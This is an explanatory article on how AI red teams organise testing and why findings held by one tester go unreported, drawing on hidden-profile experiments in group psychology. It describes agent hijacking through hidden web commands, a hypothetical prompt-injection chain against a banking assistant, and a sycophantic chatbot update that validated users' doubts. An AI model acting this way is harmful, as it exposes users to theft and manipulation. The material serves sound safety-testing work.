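# Team composition and information pooling in AI red teams

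## What is an AI red team, and how can a known failure go unreported?

An AI red team is a group of people, AI agents or both that tries to make an AI system fail in order to report how it fails. Its members might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or hide a command in a web page to see whether an AI agent (a system that browses, sends email or makes purchases for a user) follows it. They are looking for failure modes, which are repeatable ways the system behaves harmfully or wrongly.

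*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American military simulations kept the colours during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. After the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 blamed the intelligence agencies for a "failure to connect the dots", the Pentagon created formal red team units. AI developers took the term from cybersecurity, and its meaning became somewhat less precise. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agreed that the field had no best practices for red teaming (CSET, 2025).

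Large developers keep red teams on staff and also bring in outside experts, as OpenAI has done since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Some developers hire specialist firms, whose staff are among the people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), and some pay crowdworkers, who do short tasks for a fee through online platforms. Members of the wider public can take part through open competitions. In one hosted by the company Gray Swan, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

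AI systems now do much of the attacking too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent that the company uses to train and test its models, alongside human testers inside and outside the company. For the preceding model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, single methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

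OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) divides what a red team produces into issues, examples and attacks. An issue is a type of harm, such as hate speech, an example is a particular instance of it, and an attack is the input that produces that instance. Developers often turn the attacks into permanent tests. Before releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI reran prompts that red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety had written to extract dangerous biological information. Without the surrounding filters, the new model responded safely to 87.9% of them, compared with 77.9% for an earlier model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

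*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main objective of red teaming as coverage, a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Coverage is easier to work with when defined more narrowly, as the share of a system's failure modes that at least one tester finds. Nobody knows how many failure modes a system has. CSET points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can never prove that none is left.

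### One campaign, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of how a developer organises outside testers. It divides a red-teaming campaign into four steps. This section uses DALL-E 3, a later image generator, as its running example. A "finding" here means a failure mode, or evidence of one, that a tester has observed.

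OpenAI's staff first draw up a threat model, a structured list of who might do what harm with the system, and recruit a cohort of testers to match. For DALL-E 3 the priorities were misleading images and biased depictions of people, whereas for the language model GPT-4 they had included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. This choice limits what the team can discover, though no finding can be lost yet because testing has not begun. If the staff have not thought of a danger, they may recruit nobody who would recognise it. Outside testers can later broaden what is tested, but they draw on their own fields.

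Next, OpenAI decides which versions of the system the testers may use. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and a finished product shows what a user could get out of it. This choice of version creates the first chance for a finding to be lost. Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early version may be obsolete once the developer has updated the system, and often they will be. But a developer who sets a finding aside for that reason is predicting that the attack no longer works, and can confirm this only by repeating the attack on the new version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced reported jailbreaks, fixed them and tested again, which provides this confirmation for any attack that somebody has reported.

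The third step covers instructions, interfaces and documentation. Some testers get open-ended instructions, while others get fixed domains or a data-labelling interface that steers them into specific tasks. A tester assigned to election misinformation who happens to find a privacy leak then has to decide whether reporting it is part of their job.

Each tester also writes up their own findings, usually in a set format with the prompt, the system's output, a category, a risk level and notes explaining the rating. Findings can be lost at this stage without anyone noticing. A tester may leave something out because they assume it is minor, won't happen again or has also been noticed by a colleague. Behaviour that emerges over a long conversation or across several connected tools is also hard to record as a single prompt and output, and Ahmad and colleagues say that documentation will have to change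 to capture it.

In the last step, OpenAI's staff combine the write-ups. They check which examples fall under an existing policy and whether those examples violate it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one. Outside testers and the company do not always agree on what is acceptable, so a finding may go no further because staff do not consider it a failure. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) raises the question of who gets to define problematic behaviour in red teaming generally. Staff also select among the findings when they build automated tests. After open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI wrote tests for selected subdomains, using GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the testers' originals.

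Testers do not meet to compare notes in any of the four steps. Each tester documents findings alone, and the developer combines the write-ups. This prevents colleagues from dismissing a tester's finding, but only the staff who read the write-ups are in a position to notice that two of them are related.

Findings can also go unpublished after the team has reported them. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a two-day exercise under a program of the US standards agency NIST found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. The team wrote down its findings, but they never became public, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). Withholding can also be defensible. OpenAI, for example, left the details of successful attacks out of its ChatGPT agent document to avoid giving attackers a guide.

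### Three kinds of private knowledge

One tester may have a complete finding, an untested suspicion or a partial clue that the others lack. To see why the difference matters, suppose Asha, Bram, Carla and Dov are testing an assistant that reads a bank customer's email and makes payments. At the end of the week, they must recommend whether the bank should release it. All four know that the assistant refused every direct request to pay a stranger, asked for confirmation before each payment in the standard tests, and ignored hostile commands in web pages. On those facts, the bank should release it.

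Suppose Asha has a prompt that makes the assistant reveal another customer's balance every time she tries it. Her finding is complete because it is enough on its own to show her that the bank should hold the release, and her colleagues need only read her entry to agree. The team has to merge four lists, but it doesn't have to piece together separate findings to reach that conclusion. The finding can still be left out if Asha doesn't share it or an editor cuts her entry.

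Suppose instead that Bram thinks the assistant grows pushy about loans when a customer mentions debt, but he ran out of time to check. Pooling can't settle an untested suspicion like this, because his colleagues have no missing piece to add. Somebody has to run the test. Until then, the suspicion is easy to overrule. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that some of the company's in-house expert testers, who were model designers and not a red team, had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so nobody had measured the problem, and the company launched the update because its other measurements looked good.

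Now suppose that each tester has seen one piece of ordinary behaviour:

- Asha has seen the assistant open attachments from unknown senders when a customer wants the inbox summarised.
- Bram has seen it copy passages from attachments into its long-term notes.
- Carla has seen it treat those notes as the customer's own instructions.
- Dov has seen it skip the confirmation step when the customer's instructions waive it.

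Each item looks like a convenience by itself, but together they let a stranger empty the account by emailing a document that says to pay a certain invoice without asking. The attack fails if any one of them is missing. A tester who has only one of these partial clues, along with the three reassuring facts that everybody knows, will sensibly vote to release.

Only this last version has the structure that psychologists call a hidden profile, a decision task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and members can find the right one only by combining their unshared facts. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) define shared information as what every member of a group holds and unshared information as what only one member holds. In their example, three people choose between options A and B using eleven equally convincing facts, seven for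 A and four for B. All three know the four facts for B and one fact for A, and the other six facts for A are split among them, two each. So each person knows three facts for A and four for B and prefers B, although the group as a whole holds seven for A. Information pooling means bringing such scattered facts into the group's common record and using them. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, discussion mostly failed to achieve this.

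This structure is hard to achieve. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) had a language model write 200 candidate tasks and kept only the 57 that met two conditions. Before any discussion, AI agents with all the facts had to choose correctly at least 80% of the time, and agents with only their own portion at most 20% of the time. Asha's leaked balance would fail the second condition because Asha can answer correctly alone. Bram's suspicion would fail the first because even someone who knew everything the four of them know could not tell whether he is right.

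These distinctions are less clear in practice. Four testers who each find a model slightly off, for unrelated reasons, may hold something closer to partial clues than to four separate hunches. Red teams also differ from the laboratory groups in two ways that should help them. First, they usually submit a list and don't have to agree on one option, so a hidden profile arises only when somebody has to reach a judgement from the fragments, for example about severity or release. Second, Stasser and Titus studied only questions of judgement, where no accepted logic proves an answer right, whereas anyone on the bank team who suspects the attack can try it.

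### Reporting loss

Reporting loss is the share of findings held by at least one member that never reach the team's report. It differs from failure to discover, which is a shortfall in coverage. Take complete findings only, and count each failure mode once. If a system has F failure modes, testers between them have found K, and R of those K appear in the report, then

coverage = K / F

reporting loss = (K − R) / K

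and the share of all failure modes that reaches the report, R / F, equals coverage × (1 − reporting loss).

If a system has 40 failure modes, a team that finds 20 and reports 15 has a coverage of 50% and a reporting loss of 25%. A team that finds 15 and reports them all has a coverage of 37.5% and no reporting loss. The developer receives 15 failure modes in both cases, so it cannot tell from the reports which team left findings out. But the first team needs a better way to collect what its members know, while the second needs more or different testers.

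A partial clue left out of the report is lost evidence, so it counts as reporting loss. It also lowers coverage, because the failure mode it points to remains undiscovered until someone joins the clues. Experimenters can count lost clues because they planted them, but a red team generally cannot, since recognising a clue requires knowing about the failure it belongs to.

Two related questions are whether a red team reports what its members know and whether the team's composition determines what they know. A developer who recruits testers with little in common may increase coverage, but more of the team's findings will then each be known to only one tester, who has to get that finding into the report alone.

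## What did the hidden-profile experiments find?

In the experiment that introduced the problem, Stasser and Titus had 228 psychology students at Miami University in Ohio choose a student body president in groups of four. They invented three candidates and wrote sixteen facts about each, on topics such as grades, hobbies and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had already rated these facts as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. A counted as the best candidate only because those students had rated more of his facts as positive.

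Some groups got every fact. In the others, each member read ten of the sixteen facts about each candidate. Eight of the ten went to all four members and two went to that member alone. Stasser and Titus chose which facts to split up. In one set of groups they wanted everyone to arrive favouring B, so they gave each member all of A's bad points and only two of his good ones, and did nearly the opposite for B:

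| Candidate | What each member read | What the four members held together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative |
| B | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative |
| C | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative |

Each member's sheet listed two good points and four bad ones about A, and four good points and one bad one about B. The good points about A differed from sheet to sheet, so the four members together had eight. Each member also had a different bad point about B. If they had shared everything on their sheets, A would have come out ahead, with twice as many good points as either rival and no more bad ones.

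In another set of groups, Stasser and Titus distributed the facts about A in the same way but split the other facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C. They expected this disagreement to produce a more thorough discussion.

The students studied their sheets, privately named a favourite and handed the sheets back. After writing down every fact they could remember, they went to a separate room to discuss the candidates and agree on one. Each then privately named a favourite again and repeated the memory test. The experimenters had warned the students that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

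| How the facts were distributed | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 85% | 15 of 18 |
| Split, with B as the common favourite | 25% | 20% | 5 of 21 |
| Split, with B and C as rival favourites | 21% | 17% | 2 of 17 |

When the facts were split among members, support for A fell slightly after discussion. In the common-favourite groups, support for B rose from 61% to 75%, and 15 of the 21 groups chose him. The groups with rival favourites chose A even less often, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

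The number of members who favoured each candidate before the discussion was a better guide to the group's choice. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had at least as many initial supporters as any rival. All seven groups that chose A despite the split facts included at least two members who already preferred him.

The memory tests fit this pattern. After discussion, members of the groups with split facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, although they could have learned those from their colleagues.

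### Money and memory

Students may not care who wins an imaginary election, and they may not want the same things from a president. Even among those who read everything, a third initially preferred B or C. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, dealt with both problems by paying participants according to which candidate their group chose. In their experiment, 24 students at Ohio State University took part in a series of elections, including the two arrangements of split facts from 1985. Each good point about the chosen candidate earned every group member a dollar, and each bad point cost them fifty cents. With the facts split as in the first table above, choosing A paid $6 and choosing B paid $2, but the facts on a member's own sheet added up to $3.50 for B and nothing for A.

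The payments made preferences more uniform. Before discussion, 90% of the students preferred B in these elections, compared with 61% in the original experiment. The payments did not make the groups any better at finding A. Groups working from memory picked the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. When the students could keep their sheets during the discussion, nearly all the groups found the best candidate. Those elections always came last in the session, so practice may have contributed, but the improvement was very large.

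In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues shortened the list of facts enough that groups should have solved just over 75% of the problems, based on what individuals could remember. The groups solved 35%. The paper attributes most of the shortfall to errors in remembering unshared facts, which other group members could not correct.

AI red teamers normally have a written log of their prompts and the system's replies, so they are more like the students who kept their sheets. However, those students also had a checklist of all sixteen characteristics on which the candidates differed, so they could see which entries were still blank and ask who had the missing information. A red team has no such list, and nobody on the bank team knew to ask whether the system treated its notes as the customer's instructions. Carla may have that behaviour in her log and still not think to mention it, because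 it looked like a convenience to her.

### The meta-analyses

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) is a meta-analysis, meaning that it statistically combines the results of many studies. It drew 101 effects from 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found that groups mentioned shared facts about two standard deviations more than unshared ones. If groups vary along a bell curve, only about 2% of them would mention unshared facts at least as much as the average group mentions shared ones.

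Groups facing a hidden profile were also eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. This figure probably compares odds. If it compared percentages, groups facing a hidden profile could succeed at most 12.5% of the time, but Stasser and Titus's groups succeeded 18% of the time and those in Lightle and colleagues' second experiment 35%. If the figure does compare odds, and fully informed groups succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), then groups facing a hidden profile succeed about 33% of the time (odds of 1 to 2).

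Lu, Yuan and McLeod distinguished two measures of how well a group pools what its members know. Information coverage is the proportion of the unshared information that the group mentions at all. Discussion focus is the proportion of the discussion that goes to unshared information. In the 1985 design with B as the common favourite, the four members held 24 unshared facts between them, each known to only one member. A group that mentioned 18 of these once each, but repeated the shared facts so often that it made 90 mentions in all, would have 75% coverage and 20% focus. A group that mentioned six unshared facts and six shared ones, once each, and then voted would have a more balanced discussion, with 50% focus, but only 25% coverage.

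Information coverage matters more than discussion focus. Its correlation with decision quality was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.25 for discussion focus. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (2021), describe the 0.56 correlation as a large effect. So a group can apparently spend a lot of time on what everybody knows and still decide well, provided that the other facts come out at some point. Information coverage measures how much of what individual members know reaches the group, which makes it roughly the opposite of reporting loss. It has little to do with the share of a system's failure modes that a red team discovers.

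*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) gives some support to this reading. The experimenters asked groups of three to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They gave half the information to every member and divided the rest among the three. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

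In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) analyzed 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, including studies of tasks without a hidden profile. Teams that shared more information performed better, with an overall correlation of 0.42. The correlation was 0.50 in studies that looked at whether members raised facts that only they held, and 0.32 in studies of how openly a team communicated in general.

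They also confirmed the bias towards shared facts, reporting a correlation of 0.69. By the standard formula, that corresponds to about 1.9 standard deviations (the paper gives 1.38, apparently from a cruder conversion). This is very close to Lu, Yuan and McLeod's figure, but the two meta-analyses share some experiments, so they do not independently confirm each other. The bias was stronger on questions of judgement (0.86) than on questions with a demonstrably right answer (0.62), though only four studies looked at judgement. For a red team, this suggests that the bias is a greater risk in a meeting about how severe a failure is than in one about whether an attack works.

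Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams share more information when everyone already knows it, when more members could have reached the right decision alone, and when members are similar to one another. Teams of specialists from different fields tend to share less, even though they have the most to gain from sharing.

A developer who recruits a biologist, a fraud investigator and a security engineer for a red team because their knowledge doesn't overlap should expect them to tell one another less than three security engineers would. But the effect of similarity looks modest. Across nine studies, the correlation between similarity and information sharing was 0.22, so similarity accounts for about 5% of the variation between teams. The finding about members who could have decided correctly alone shows a stronger correlation, 0.52, but comes from only four studies.

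### Teams of physicians

In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) asked teams of three physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. The researchers gave some of the information about each patient to all three physicians and divided the rest among them. The physicians behaved much as the students had in the student elections. They were more likely to discuss shared information than unshared information, and they brought it up earlier.

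The order in which facts emerge could matter because a team that stops early will have heard mostly what it already knew. Team leaders partly counteracted this by repeating more case information than other members did, and by repeating unshared information at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. In a second paper, also called *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found that pooling unshared information made the teams' diagnoses more accurate overall, while pooling shared information did not.

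Neither result shows that a hidden profile causes wrong diagnoses, since a case could be hard for other reasons. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, tested for this effect by comparing cases with and without a hidden profile. They formed 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Each member watched a different version of a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient. Some information was in all three versions and some in only one, and in half the cases a correct diagnosis depended on information in only one version. The teams gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in those cases than in the control cases. According to the review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (2019), the participants' experience made no significant difference to accuracy in this study.

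These experiments are good evidence that the result is not limited to undergraduates, but the setting was still artificial. Christensen and colleagues assembled their teams for the study, and the doctors could not ask the patient more questions, as they could on a ward. A red team can test the system again, but that helps only after someone's remark has raised a doubt.

Red teams also often work remotely. *Zoom and its Discontents* (2023), a paper on group decisions in paediatric cardiology, cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's finding that groups communicating by computer brought up as much unshared information as groups meeting in person, and made equally good decisions. Having a red team meet in person is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

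### Are hidden profiles common outside the laboratory?

In all the hidden-profile experiments, researchers distributed the facts so that the members' own information would mislead them. A sceptic may reasonably say that such experiments show how to make a group fail, and ask how often real groups face similar conditions.

Stasser and Titus's own paper contains some support for the sceptic. Its three-person example has eleven facts, seven for option A and four for B, and the paper lists other ways to distribute them. In one, each person knows three facts for A and two for B, so all three prefer A from the start and could choose correctly without any discussion. Spending the whole meeting on shared facts would not harm their decision.

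Distributing these eleven facts at random would rarely produce a hidden profile. Suppose each of the three people independently knows a random seven. A person's facts will favour B only if they include all four facts for B, which happens about 11% of the time. All three people will favour B about 0.12% of the time, and at least two will about 3% of the time. Hidden profiles are also hard to produce on purpose. Li and colleagues had to discard most of the tasks their language model wrote.

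But this calculation assumes that people get their information at random. In organisations they don't, because colleagues in one department read the same documents and talk mostly to one another. *When Identities, Interests, and Information Collide* (2012) argues that subgroups within a team can create hidden profiles, because members' loyalties and interests affect who has which information and where it goes. The chapter supports this with an extended example of a hypothetical team, which shows how hidden profiles could arise without an experimenter but not how often they do.

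Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, treat a hidden profile as an opportunity for a group to decide better than any of its members could alone. If the members' own facts already point to the right answer, a vote is enough, and discussion adds little to the quality of the choice. On this view, even if hidden profiles are rare, they include the cases in which it is worth bringing together people with different information.

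This is a good reason to study hidden profiles, but a manager can't infer from it how much effort to put into guarding against them. If only one decision in a hundred has this structure, a lengthy procedure for drawing out unshared facts will waste time in the other ninety-nine. Whether the procedure is still worthwhile depends on how bad the hundredth decision could be. Groups also meet for reasons other than finding the best answer. Nicholson and colleagues mention the legitimacy of a joint decision and people's commitment to carrying it out.

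Some evidence suggests that sharing information matters even on tasks without a hidden profile. In Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's meta-analysis, teams that shared more tended to perform better on these tasks too, with correlations of 0.36 for questions with a right answer and 0.37 for questions of judgement. Each figure comes from only four studies, though, and good management may lead a team both to share more and to perform better.

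None of these arguments draws on a sample of real decisions with a record of what each person knew beforehand, which is the evidence most needed to resolve the dispute. Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) reviewed three decades of work and concluded that variations on Stasser and Titus's design had reached maturity. They urged researchers to move to novel settings closer to the dynamic way teams handle information. Researchers have continued to use the original design. Nicholson and colleagues used a hidden profile about hiring to test a remedy, and *HiddenBench* (2025) gives hidden profiles to groups of AI agents. Studies like these can show what groups do when they meet a hidden profile, but not how often groups meet one in real decisions, because the experimenter creates it.

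There is reason to expect hidden profiles in AI red teams more often than chance would produce them, because developers tend to fix the failures that everyone knows about or delay a release over them. By the time a team has to recommend for or against release, the shared facts are therefore likely to be reassuring, such as good results on the standard tests. Any remaining bad news will more often have been seen by only one or two people. A hidden profile also requires that nobody's private information be enough to reveal the danger. This rules out complete findings such as Asha's leaked balance, and is more likely with failures that run through several tools or a long series of conversations.

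## Why do groups leave out what only one member knows, and what helps?

Any of the four people on the bank team can mention the good test results, but only Carla can mention her observation about the assistant's notes. The test results are therefore more likely to come up in their meeting, even if everyone wants the right decision, remembers everything and has an open mind. This is the simplest explanation for what happens in hidden-profile experiments. Psychologists have added three others: people settle on an answer before they hear the evidence, they misremember what they read, or they have reasons to keep it to themselves.

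### Only one person can mention an unshared fact

Stasser and Titus developed the simplest explanation in 1987, and the mathematics is short. Assume that each member who holds a fact mentions it with probability p, whatever the others do. One member stays silent about it with probability 1 − p, and n members all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the fact comes up is therefore

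1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who holds a fact independently has a 0.3 probability of mentioning it, the probability that the fact comes up is 1 − 0.7^4, or 0.76, when four people hold it and 0.30 when only one does.

| Members | Chance that a member mentions a fact they hold | Chance that a shared fact comes up | Chance that an unshared fact comes up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
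| 8 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 | almost 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Doubling the group to eight widens the gap, because the four new members can mention only the shared fact. Even this probably overstates how well large groups do, since eight people in an hour's meeting have half as much time each as four. If p halves as a result, the shared fact is about as likely to come up as it was in the group of four, but the unshared fact is only half as likely.

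Hidden profiles are especially hard because the group needs several unshared facts at once. The bank team can see the attack only if all four testers mention their clues. With p at 0.3, that happens less than 1% of the time. If two testers had seen each clue, all four clues would come up about 7% of the time. If only one tester had seen each clue but everyone mentioned 90% of what they knew, all four would come up 66% of the time.

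Real groups show a smaller gap than the formula predicts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, filmed groups of three as they chose a pilot for an airline. The groups mentioned 55% of the unshared facts. With p at 0.55, the formula predicts that they would mention 91% of the shared facts, but they mentioned 79%. People who have read the same fact probably tend to agree on whether it is worth mentioning, so their chances of mentioning it are not independent.

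The formula also covers only whether a fact comes up at all. In the same discussions, groups repeated a shared fact 2.2 times on average and an unshared one 1.8 times. One possible reason is that other members can confirm a shared fact but not an unshared one. Stewart and Stasser (1995), cited by Lightle and colleagues, suggested that the lack of confirmation makes groups less likely to endorse unshared facts or include them in a written report. If so, a team can lose a finding even after someone has mentioned it.

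*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) points out that new information means little to people who have already agreed on an answer, so groups tend to stop before they have run through the facts they share. Longer meetings should help if the group keeps talking past that point, because it will have little left to mention except unshared facts.

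### Announcing who knows what

Telling a group who is likely to have unshared facts can help bring them out. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery. Together the members had every clue, but each person's copy lacked some of those that identified the culprit. The experimenters told some groups which member had extra information about which suspect. Those groups mentioned more unshared clues and were more likely to name the right suspect.

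In other groups, the experimenters only forewarned individual members that they would receive more information about a particular suspect, and this did not have the same benefits. Stasser and colleagues concluded that members have to know which subject each of them is responsible for. If Carla's colleagues know that she covered the assistant's notes, they can ask her about them, and she knows that nobody else will bring them up.

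It may be enough for most of a group to know who its expert is. Researchers writing on Social Science Space, a website about social research, gave one member of each group more information than the rest and varied how many colleagues knew who that expert was. Groups discussed unique facts much more thoroughly when a majority knew who the expert was than when half or fewer did.

Greitemeyer and colleagues doubt that such remedies are practical, because real groups hardly ever know in advance which facts are shared. But the murder-mystery groups did not know that either. They knew only who had extra information about each suspect. An organiser who has assigned people to different subjects can likewise tell the group who covered each subject, without knowing what anyone found.

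Another remedy is to present the task as a problem with a right answer instead of a matter of judgement. In a 1992 experiment by Stasser and Stewart, which Greitemeyer and colleagues cite, this reduced the bias towards shared facts. It is not enough by itself. Greitemeyer and colleagues told the groups in their own study that one option was the best and paid a bonus for finding it, but the groups solved only 7% of the hidden profiles.

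### Deciding before hearing the evidence

In one of the groups choosing a pilot, the members told one another whom they preferred, found that they agreed and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts. Psychologists call this negotiating preferences. In a hidden profile it nearly always leads to the wrong choice, because hardly anyone starts out preferring the right one.

Early preferences can lead people to the wrong choice even when nobody negotiates and all the information is shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read the transcript of a fictitious discussion in which the speakers disclosed every fact. Most participants whose initial information was misleading still failed to find the best candidate. Participants also rated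 facts that supported their first choice as more important and accurate, and this bias statistically accounted for their tendency to stick with that choice.

*Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) suggests that people examine a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe. Closer examination turns up more weaknesses, so unwelcome facts look worse on average, even when pride isn't involved and people are trying to be fair.

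Faulmüller and colleagues also saw two weaknesses in the 2003 experiments. The speakers in the transcript confirmed one another's shared facts, which may have made those facts more convincing. A transcript is also a clumsy way to present evidence, so readers may have failed to piece the facts together.

To test the effect of confirmation, the researchers gave some participants information that favoured candidate C. The facts that speakers confirmed in the transcript favoured B, and the full set of facts favoured A. If confirmation were responsible, these participants should have moved to B, but 58% stayed with C, 23% chose A and 19% chose B.

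In a second experiment, Faulmüller and colleagues dropped the transcript and put all the facts on three printed lists:

| Procedure | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One person reads one list, names a favourite, then gets the other two lists | 25% |
| One person gets all three lists at once | 78% |
| Three people read one list each, name favourites, then discuss | 7% |

The people in the first two rows had the same three lists in front of them when they made their final choice, and differed only in whether they had already named a favourite. Each figure comes from 15 to 18 individuals or groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 25% and 78% is too large to put down to chance.

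The researchers estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason alone, even if members exchanged everything they knew. A simple calculation gives a similar failure rate. If each of three members has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, and anyone who sees it can convince the other two, the group has a 58% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.75^3) and a 42% chance of failing.

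One remedy is for groups to share facts before preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some groups to do this and others to share preferences first. The groups that began with facts solved 40% of the hidden profiles, compared with 7% for the others. Among people working alone, 61% found the answer when they didn't know their supposed colleagues' preferences, compared with 28% when they did.

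Greitemeyer and colleagues list three earlier studies in which telling groups to collect all the information before stating preferences did not reduce the bias towards shared facts. These results may be compatible with the 2010 ones, because the earlier studies measured which facts groups mentioned, while the 2010 study measured whether they found the answer. People who don't know their colleagues' preferences might mention much the same facts but weigh them more fairly.

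Nicholson and colleagues report two other ways to make people reconsider. In a 2015 study by Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer, some groups resolved to review the advantages of the options they had not favoured, and others also made an "if-then" plan for when to do so. The groups with a plan made better decisions. In their own study, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their hiring decision had already gone badly wrong, explain why, and consider what they could do about it. This improved both the exchange of information and the decisions.

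### Real disagreement and assigned disagreement

In Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment, groups whose members had rival favourites did no better than the rest. Stasser and Titus had expected them to do better, as they should if early agreement is the problem. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the experiment was a poor test, because the intended pattern of preferences appeared in at most 15 of the groups.

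*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) reports more promising results from groups of three choosing among three candidates for a professorship. Groups whose members all preferred different candidates made the right choice half the time. Groups with a lone dissenter did so 5% of the time, and unanimous groups never did. But when all three members preferred different candidates, one of them must have preferred the right one, and that person's advocacy, rather than disagreement itself, could explain the result.

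The airline experiment removed this problem by adding a fourth candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave the best candidate seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others four good and six bad. Every member read a selection of these points that made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. They asked for each person's favourite before forming the groups, so that they could make some groups of people who agreed and others of people who disagreed.

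| Preferences before discussion | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Divided, with nobody for the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Divided, with one member for the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

So disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, although the difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant. Having one member who favoured the right candidate helped much more, even though that member had no better information than the others and could not prove the point alone. Whether a group had one dissenter or three different favourites made no difference to its decisions.

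Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous ones, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. They were also less inclined to repeat shared facts and facts that suited the speaker. People arguing over two bad candidates brought up more information about the good one, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues doubt that longer discussion alone would be enough, because other experimenters had made groups discuss more without improving their choices.

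Composing groups this way is often impractical because the organiser has to know what people think before the meeting and be free to choose who attends. Devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's preferred option whether or not they believe the argument, is much easier to arrange.

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested a version with rotating roles. In groups of three, each member argued for a different option for three minutes, and then they swapped until everyone had argued for every option. Half of the 28 groups used this procedure. All the groups worked on four decisions, such as which flat to rent, and the first three were hidden profiles.

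The groups with assigned roles mentioned 44% of the unshared facts, compared with 38% for groups that talked freely, and their advantage grew with practice. But they did not make significantly better decisions. In 74 of the 81 cases where members' starting preferences allowed a prediction, the group chose what most or all of its members had favoured at first. How much unshared information a group mentioned did not predict its choice on the hidden profiles, which is surprising given the strong correlation in Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis. Perhaps neither set of groups mentioned enough facts to reveal the answer. The experiment was also small, with about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

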